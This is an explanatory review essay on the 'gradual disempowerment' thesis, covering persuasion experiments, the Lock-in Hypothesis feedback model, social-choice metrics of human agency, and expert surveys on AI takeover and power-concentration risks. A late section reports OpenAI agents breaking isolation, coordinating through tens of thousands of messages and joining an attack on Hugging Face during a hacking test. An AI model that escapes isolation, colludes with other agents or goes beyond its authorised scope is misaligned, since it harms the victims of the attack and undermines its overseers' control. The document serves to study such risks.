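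These experiments are good evidence that AI can replace skilled people in one cultural role, persuasion, at least in writing and between strangers. They don't show culture escaping human control, since people chose what the AI should argue for. The researchers' concern is closer to power concentration. Rich organisations might buy the best AI persuaders, or AI companies might decide which causes their models will support. The researchers also acknowledge that cheap persuasion could help small charities compete with large ones.

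According to the study, the number of people who see a message varies far more than how persuasive each message is. This matters for an earlier suggestion that defenders of human control might need only 1% of the content budget if AI made good writing almost free. That share might be enough in a conversation where both sides have the same AI, but a campaign with 1% of the budget might write equally good messages and still reach too few people to matter.

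### Do chatbots make people think alike?

In Kulveit and colleagues' account, AI would also help determine which ideas survive. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) studied one way this could go wrong. Suppose many people suspect that a certain diet works. A chatbot learns this from them and repeats it, and each person takes the answer as independent confirmation, even though it partly reflects their own opinion. They become more confident, the next version of the chatbot learns from that confidence, and the cycle continues.

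Their mathematical model has one AI system and a group of people who consult it but never talk to one another. The group becomes permanently confident in a false belief if

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1,

where N − 1 is the number of people, λ₁ is how much weight the AI gives each person's opinion compared with its own, and λ₂ is how much weight each person gives the AI's. With 100 people and both weights at 0.2, the result is 4, so a false belief takes hold. If both weights are 0.05, the result is 0.25 and the group eventually finds the truth.

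A chatbot with millions of users does not necessarily exceed this threshold, because an AI system with more users may give each one less weight. If it gives all of them together the same weight as its own opinion, λ₁ is 1/(N − 1) and the condition becomes λ₂ > 1 for any number of users, which means people would have to trust the AI more than themselves. The model also leaves out fact-checking and anything the AI learns from sources other than its users, both of which would help people escape a false belief.

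Qiu and colleagues ran a simulation in which 100 AI agents, playing ordinary people, consulted an AI authority that had learned its opinions from them. On all four topics, the agents' varied opinions converged near one end of the range. Some of this may reflect how language models respond to instructions, since an agent told to trust an authority will probably change its mind more readily than a person would.

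To study real people, the researchers used WildChat, a collection of about 838,000 conversations in which 167,062 people used OpenAI's models over a year. They measured how much the ideas about morality, politics or religion in users' messages differed from one another. This diversity fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of the cheaper GPT-3.5. But the trend turned downwards after each of the three model updates they could study, as one would expect if new versions feed people's opinions back to them.

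Another test followed the most active 1% of users and adjusted for influences such as language and the passage of time. All six measures of diversity fell after updates, but only two fell by a statistically significant amount, and the researchers' preferred measure wasn't one of them. They call this early-stage evidence. What people type is also an imperfect measure of what they believe. Someone might ask about fewer moral questions after an update because the new version is better at writing cover letters, without any change in their moral views.

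The results give some support to the idea of a feedback loop but don't show that anyone has lost control of their culture. AI companies could run a much better test by giving randomly chosen users a model that hadn't learned from recent conversations, then comparing their opinions with those of other users a year later.

### A way to measure who decides

The most developed work on institutions is a mathematical model that uses no observations. In their April 2026 report, Moon and Boudreaux used *social choice theory*, which studies how groups turn individual preferences into decisions. Their basic unit is the *decisive coalition*, a group whose agreement is enough to settle a matter. A decisive coalition is minimal if it needs every member.

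Suppose a planning board has five members and decides by majority. Any three members who agree can settle a decision, which makes ten possible minimal coalitions. The three routes by which Moon and Boudreaux think AI could reduce human agency would change the board in different ways:

| Route | What happens to the board | What happens to its minimal coalitions |
|---|---|---|
| Human disenfranchisement | Software replaces two members, and the board shrinks to three people | There are three, each with two people |
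| AI enfranchisement | AI systems take two of the five seats | There are still ten, but only one has no AI member |
| Agenda control | Five people keep their seats, but an AI system shows them only three of 20 proposals | There are still ten, all human, but none can approve the other 17 proposals |

In the second case, people still hold a majority of the seats, but they must all agree to pass anything without an AI system's vote. The third case is the hardest to notice. Boudreaux told RAND it would be practically invisible, because people wouldn't know which options they had missed.

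Besides the number of people in decisive coalitions, Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how these coalitions are distributed and how large the minimal ones are. In the worst case, a single minimal coalition decides everything. Whether that is a loss of human control depends on who the members are. A jury that must be unanimous also has only one minimal coalition, its twelve members, and humans are still in control. A single coalition made up of a general and his two deputies would be a concentration of power. A single coalition would amount to gradual disempowerment only if it contained no people, or people who couldn't refuse to go along with the AI systems.

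Real institutions are harder to describe than a planning board, because informal influence often matters more than the voting rules. Boudreaux suggests some practical warning signs, such as how often people override an AI system's recommendations, how long they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision the system handles. These signs need careful interpretation, because if officials override a system half as often as they did last year, the system may have improved or the officials may have stopped checking. An agency could test whether officials are still checking by mixing some deliberately bad recommendations in with the real ones.

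The same report recommends setting minimum levels of human participation in areas such as defence and critical infrastructure, and testing whether an organisation could return decisions to people. A hospital could, for instance, run its admissions without AI for one day a month and record what went wrong. That would provide direct evidence about lost skills, which the study of Claude conversations couldn't. In June 2026, Boudreaux told RAND that his team was still developing its "agency audits", which would assess how a new AI model might affect human decision-making.

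### How the evidence matches the six claims

Several of the January paper's six claims have more than one part, and the parts often have different amounts of support:

| Claim | Relevant evidence | How direct is it? |
|---|---|---|
| Societal systems serve people fairly well now, but this might not last | Countries with similar resources treat their people very differently | Indirect |
| They serve people partly because they need them | The history of welfare states and oil-rich autocracies | Indirect |
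| As they need people less, people lose influence | The employment gap for young workers | Direct but disputed on whether employers need some people less; none on lost influence |
| AI systems may pursue harmful rewards more effectively than people did | Users approve of conversations that could mislead them, and false claims persuade as well as true ones | Direct on the existence of such rewards; indirect on what AI systems will do about them |
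| Misalignment in one system makes the others worse | Companies already lobby governments, and AI can change political opinions | Direct on the connection; none on AI making the combined result worse |
| People could permanently lose control, which would be a catastrophe | The wage model and other theoretical arguments | None |

Even if AI caused the whole 19% gap, that would show only that employers needed fewer young workers in some occupations. Kulveit and colleagues' main prediction is about what happens next, when companies and governments no longer have to take such people's wishes into account. The evidence is weakest for this prediction and consists of historical comparisons, mostly with countries that were never democracies.

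This is at most weak evidence against the prediction. Most working-age adults in rich countries still have jobs, and their governments still depend on the taxes they pay, so the conditions for the predicted loss of influence don't yet exist. Researchers could look for early signs where exposed jobs disappear fastest. If a city lost much of its income from office work, for example, they could check whether its council became less responsive to the residents who had lost that work than to others, after allowing for the fall in its budget. If the council stayed responsive, that would count only slightly against the theory, because those residents could still vote and the rest of the country would still need workers.

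There is also no agreed measure that would replace these separate findings. Moon and Boudreaux wrote in April 2026 that no widely accepted metrics existed for tracking the erosion of human decision-making. The planned Gradual Disempowerment Index would provide forecasts, which could show how worried well-informed people are and whether their worry is growing, but someone would still have to measure what happened to check whether the forecasts were right.

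## How widely was it accepted as a priority, and why in 2025?

Organisations had to judge the January paper mostly by its reasoning because there was little evidence on its main prediction. By October 2026, many recognised gradual disempowerment, or something close to it, as a possible danger. Few ranked it near the top of their priorities, and not many outside the authors' circle are known to have assigned staff to it.

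### Careers advisers and research organisations

80,000 Hours, which ranks problems for people choosing a career, dates Cody Fenwick's profiles of gradual disempowerment and AI-enabled power grabs to April 2025. In June 2026, its website menu put the two subjects in different tiers. Extreme power concentration was one of seven "core problems", along with power-seeking AI systems, engineered pandemics and climate change, while gradual disempowerment was one of six "emerging priorities", along with space governance and the moral status of digital minds.

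The lower tier also includes catastrophic AI misuse, so being placed there isn't a dismissal. But in the profile itself, Fenwick wrote only that some people should probably focus on the problem. He named four organisations where they might be able to do relevant research: Kulveit's group, Forethought Research, Rethink Priorities and Coefficient Giving, 80,000 Hours' largest funder. He didn't claim that the last three had anyone working on it.

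In May 2026, Collins looked for organisations working on the risk, "or at least noting" it, and listed four. Two of them, Kulveit's group and the AI Objectives Institute, include co-authors of the January paper. The other two, the Center for AI Safety and Secure AI Future, write about human "enfeeblement", or people coming to depend on AI for things they used to do themselves. The list leaves out RAND, which is probably the best example of an organisation that had no part in the paper but pays staff to study how AI erodes human decision-making.

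Collins also shows how the idea reached newcomers. He came across it in the weekly discussions of a course run by BlueDot Impact, an AI safety training organisation that has published its own summary of the paper. Teaching the idea costs much less than hiring someone to work on it, so its place in the course is better evidence that the idea was recognised than that it was a priority.

### How AI companies treated it

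Google DeepMind (2025) announced its approach to AGI safety on 2 April 2025, about two months after the gradual disempowerment paper appeared. DeepMind's paper, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025), divides the risks into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. A harm is structural if it comes from the interactions of many people, organisations or AI systems, and changing one person's behaviour, or one system's alignment or safety controls, would not have prevented it.

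Gradual disempowerment fits this definition well, because one trading firm that kept its human traders wouldn't have stopped its competitors from automating. Shah and colleagues also use this category for most of the failures that Critch and Krueger described in 2020.

They then left structural risks out of their plan. They reasoned that each risk often needs its own solution, often one involving new norms or institutions that an AI developer can't easily supply. They did think their technical work would help indirectly. For instance, if researchers could train a model to follow almost any goal, governments could write regulations based on goals that are hard to define precisely.

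Shah and colleagues acknowledged the problem, describing structural risks as a much bigger category than the others. They also had a reasonable point about who could fix it, since a developer can stop its own model from helping with a cyberattack but can't decide how a country pays for its schools once wages have collapsed. But DeepMind's strategy covers only misuse and misalignment. The company does employ people interested in structural risks. Two of the paper's contributors, Allan Dafoe and Séb Krier, have worked on structural questions or planned to speak about them at the post-AGI workshops.

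OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks also focused on what a single model can do. Shah and colleagues drew on OpenAI's 2023 policy and Anthropic's 2024 policy, among other sources, to list the most worrying kinds of misuse. Their list covers persuasion, cyberattacks, biological weapons, and other dangerous research, including research that speeds up AI itself. Of these, persuasion is closest to the January paper's concerns.

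Anthropic has nevertheless put people and money into parts of the problem. It employed two of the researchers who studied disempowerment in Claude conversations, and its economic research fund supports research on some of the same topics. But Anthropic does not treat gradual disempowerment as a danger that could delay a model's release.

### How international reports divided it up

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is a good test of wider acceptance, because 29 nations, the United Nations, the OECD and the European Union each nominated someone to its advisory panel. More than 100 experts contributed, and the independent experts who wrote it had full control over its content.

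According to the IISD, a research institute that follows international policy, the report sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It lists loss of control as a malfunction, and effects on jobs and human autonomy as systemic risks. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, summarises loss of control as at least one AI system operating beyond anyone's control.

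Under that definition, the early stages of gradual disempowerment wouldn't count as loss of control, because each system would still be working for the firm or ministry that bought it. A junior accountant who couldn't find work would come under jobs, and an official who had stopped thinking critically about an AI system's advice would come under autonomy. The categories have no obvious place for a state that stops listening to its citizens because it no longer needs them. A minister could therefore learn a lot about the parts of the problem without coming across the January paper's claim that they make one another worse.

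*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, published in July 2026, has five sections on assessing risk, including one on loss of control and one on downstream impacts. Researchers could study gradual disempowerment under either, but the term does not appear in any of the five headings.

### What experts ranked first

*Big Picture AI Safety*, a summary of expert interviews that apparently predates the January paper, reports that the most common story of an existential disaster was a takeover by unaligned AI. Some experts emphasised structural threats, including extreme inequality and "gradual human disempowerment".

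Later surveys seldom included direct questions about gradual disempowerment. The largest relevant one is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, in which experts from 37 countries answered the same questions in three rounds between September and November 2025. Between rounds they could read one another's reasons and change their answers. Each expert listed the three risks, out of 24, that worried them most. Weapons and cyberattacks ranked first, on 26.8% of the lists, and power centralisation ranked second, on 23.5%. Random choices would have put each risk on about 12.5%.

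Experts on power centralisation gave an average probability of 18% that it would cause catastrophic harm within five years if nothing changed, and 11% if governments and companies took practical steps against it. Catastrophic harm meant at least a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, a far lower threshold than existential catastrophe.

To explain why some risks remained so high even after those practical steps, the researchers cited Kulveit and colleagues' argument that institutions' need for people helps to keep power spread out. They concluded that safeguards inside a model couldn't solve such problems, which belonged to areas like competition policy and labour protection. The argument had therefore reached people outside its authors' circle, who used it to explain several better-known risks.

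The study's design probably lowered the ratings of slow risks. Five years is a short time for an economy to stop needing its workers, and the researchers acknowledged that experts may find it easier to imagine a security disaster reaching the threshold than a gradual social change. The experts may also worry more about AI than their colleagues do, because some of them volunteered and most rated only their own subjects.

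*Expert Survey* (May 2025) asked specialists about research on AI reliability and security. It scored each approach out of 25 by multiplying its importance by its tractability (how likely work on it is to succeed), each rated out of five. Six of the ten highest-ranked approaches were about testing for dangerous capabilities, and the top one was about forecasting capabilities. Research on interactions among many AI agents, which Critch favored, also scored well.

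This scoring favours problems that people already know how to work on. A problem rated 5 for importance and 2 for tractability gets 10 points, while monitoring AI agents got 19.7. Someone could think gradual disempowerment was the most important problem and still give it a low score, since nobody has a convincing plan for it. The survey was also small, and some of the highest scores were averages of only four people's ratings.

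In February 2026 the organisers of a small summit for leaders in existential risk work asked attendees where more resources should go. Of the 59 who let the organisers publish their answers, 43 wanted more to go to preventing human takeovers that AI makes possible, such as a permanent authoritarian state. On a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more), preventing such takeovers averaged +0.78 and preventing misaligned AI takeover averaged −0.14. The summit's summary also records broad agreement that risks from aligned AI deserved far more attention. It gives power concentration, authoritarian rule and lock-in, in which a bad arrangement becomes permanent, as examples, but doesn't mention gradual disempowerment by name.

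A commenter who appears to be Jan Kulveit objected that the organisers had invited many people who already shared their outlook and suggested they read memos that promoted work on human takeovers. He guessed that the guests represented about 30% of thinking on existential risk and AI safety. One of the organisers replied that attendees' votes soon decided which memos were most prominent, and that many people had probably answered before reading them. Even with this bias, the result is useful evidence about one influential group. Its members accepted the January paper's premise that aligned AI could leave the world in serious danger, but they mostly expected the danger to come from powerful humans.

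The median summit attendee gave a 25% chance of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment" before 2100. This estimate combines sudden and slow routes, so it is weak evidence of how likely attendees thought gradual disempowerment was. Some attendees also disagreed about what disempowerment meant. One would not count a future in which human values still had a major influence, even if people as they exist today were gone.

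Existential risk seems to matter less to AI researchers in general than to those working on AI safety. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam describes a University College London survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers and concludes that they are not especially concerned about this threat. The acceptance of gradual disempowerment as a priority within AI safety therefore doesn't imply acceptance across the field of AI.

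### Why some people found it obvious

In late 2025, participants in a forum discussion about "illegible" problems tried to explain why reactions to the paper varied so much. Illegible problems are roughly those that decision-makers find hard to see or understand and so may leave unsolved. One participant said the paper's reception showed that some people, such as Zvi Mowshowitz, found gradual disempowerment obvious, while others, such as Ryan Greenblatt, thought it would be a non-issue if researchers solved alignment or control. The same participant thought nobody had yet properly connected the argument to the traditional case for existential risk.

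This matches what Mowshowitz and Greenblatt had written. But "illegible" describes Greenblatt's position poorly, because it assumes that the problem is real and that he failed to see it. He had understood the claim well enough to dispute whether owners with loyal AI systems would lose control of what they owned, so a clearer explanation of the paper might not have changed his mind.

The participants also raised the possibility that solving alignment might speed up gradual disempowerment, if it can happen with aligned AI. For example, a hospital that doesn't trust an AI system to follow instructions has a good reason to keep its doctors, but loses that reason once the system is reliable. One participant asked whether AI safety research was worth pursuing if it could shift power away from most people. Unreliable systems have dangers of their own, so alignment isn't necessarily a mistake. But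 the concern suggests why gradual disempowerment was an awkward idea for a field in which many people work on making AI do what its users want.

### Why did it catch on in 2025?

Kulveit and others wrote more about why people avoided the problem than about why people took it up, so most of the evidence about timing comes from dates and citations. These can rule out some simple explanations, but they can't show what would have happened without the paper.

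Having a name and a paper to cite almost certainly helped the idea gain acceptance. Collins calls it the "anchor paper" on his reading list. In August 2026, Jedlička grouped it with work by Kasirzadeh, Krook, and Ishizaki and Sugiyama as part of a new class of risk scenarios. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites it in a footnote.

Kulveit and colleagues acknowledged that the risk they described matched an earlier one, the gradual handover of control to AI systems in Critch and Russell's 2023 classification. Critch and Russell had classified it under "diffusion of responsibility", which describes who is to blame. The name "gradual disempowerment" may have been easier to remember and to explain to someone outside the field because it describes what people would lose.

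The authors' standing in machine learning may also have helped, but it seems insufficient to explain why the idea spread in 2025. Duvenaud's academic post and time at Anthropic, which open the summary of his 80,000 Hours interview with Robert Wiblin, make it harder to dismiss him as someone who doesn't understand how AI works. But Russell is one of the best-known AI researchers in the world, and Christiano was at OpenAI when he wrote about slow failure in 2019. Their standing did not make the idea spread earlier.

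"Gradual Disempowerment" had several authors, and within six months of publishing it in January they had also produced a list of research projects, a newspaper article and a workshop. Critch had returned to the subject for years, but did much of that work alone. A group can answer critics, organise meetings and supervise students at the same time, so having several people involved may have mattered more than any one author's reputation.

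Visible automation of office work doesn't explain the early support for the idea very well, because good evidence of lost jobs came later. The Stanford economists didn't report a gap in young people's employment until August 2025, after the paper, the 80,000 Hours profile and the first workshop. Drago and Laine's essays on junior office jobs came out in April but were mostly predictions. People could see that AI was getting better at office tasks, which may well have made the argument more believable. The job figures are more likely to have helped later, when the idea reached the general press.

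Expectations about the pace of AI progress had also been changing for some time. Someone who expects AI to become superintelligent within a week has little reason to study how it might slowly replace civil servants. Shah and colleagues instead assumed that capabilities would improve without large jumps as long as inputs such as computing power and research effort grew gradually. But they didn't assume that progress would be gradual in calendar time. Suppose each doubling of research effort brings the same improvement. If effort doubles every year, 12 improvements take 12 years. If AI systems take over the research and effort doubles every month, the same 12 improvements take one year. Neither case involves a jump, but the second leaves much less time for institutions to change gradually.

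This expectation alone can't explain the timing. Christiano and many of the safety researchers surveyed in 2020 had moved away from the sudden scenario years earlier. Shah and colleagues also show that someone can expect fairly continuous progress and still leave it to others to address structural risks.

A change in the audience may explain more. The profile on power grabs appeared in the same month as the one on gradual disempowerment, which suggests growing interest in what could go wrong even if AI systems obeyed their users. The January paper gave people with this interest something to cite and discuss. The same interest may also have slowed acceptance of gradual disempowerment, because power concentration was a more familiar danger, and a general who wants to use AI in a coup is easier to plan against than thousands of firms that each want to save money.

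### Rogue agents and the slow problem

In July 2026 the AI safety field faced a much more dramatic event, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, August 2026) reported that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

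The response was quick. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). The following month, Axios reported in *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an investigation. An attack like this is easier to investigate than gradual disempowerment because it has a date, a victim and a specific company to question.

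It is harder to show that the attack drew attention away from gradual disempowerment. The expert surveys all took place before it, and nobody appears to have repeated them since. Jay Chooi, who runs a company that tracks what robots can do, told CBS News in October 2026 that a lot of people were talking about rogue AI hacking into data centres. He said the idea that AI could take over just by automating everything was "not in the mainstream consciousness". He put gradual disempowerment at the top of his own list of concerns and considered it as worrying as engineered pandemics.

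His remark is evidence that rogue AI was getting more attention, but not that gradual disempowerment was getting less than before. A national broadcaster had just run a long feature on gradual disempowerment, about three months after the attack. One interviewee, Margaret Mitchell, even works at Hugging Face. She talked about what happens when something goes wrong and no human still has the skill to fix it. She suggested "strategic friction", which means deliberately keeping people involved at certain steps even though the work would go faster without them. For example, a bank could make a loan officer write down her own decision before showing her the AI system's recommendation.

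Dean Ball, the OpenAI employee who gave the Harvard lecture on the "silent consensus", thought emergencies in general were crowding out longer-term questions. He spoke that autumn, while software companies were rushing to fix serious flaws that AI systems had found in the internet's basic infrastructure. He expected another urgent problem the next month and another after that, and thought governments would make much of their AI policy during these emergencies.

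The consensus Ball described is that people will inevitably lose their leading role in the world, or at least that it is very hard to imagine a future in which they keep it. He said this was the most common view he encountered of how institutions would work in future, though people mostly whispered it or left it unsaid. He strongly rejected it, speaking for himself rather than for OpenAI. His account is one person's impression, and he didn't count how many people held the belief, but it fits what Duvenaud found when he asked people at AI companies to describe a good future.

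If Ball is right, endorsements could be a misleading measure of how many people accept the forecast. People won't work on preventing the loss of human control if they think it is either unlikely or certain.
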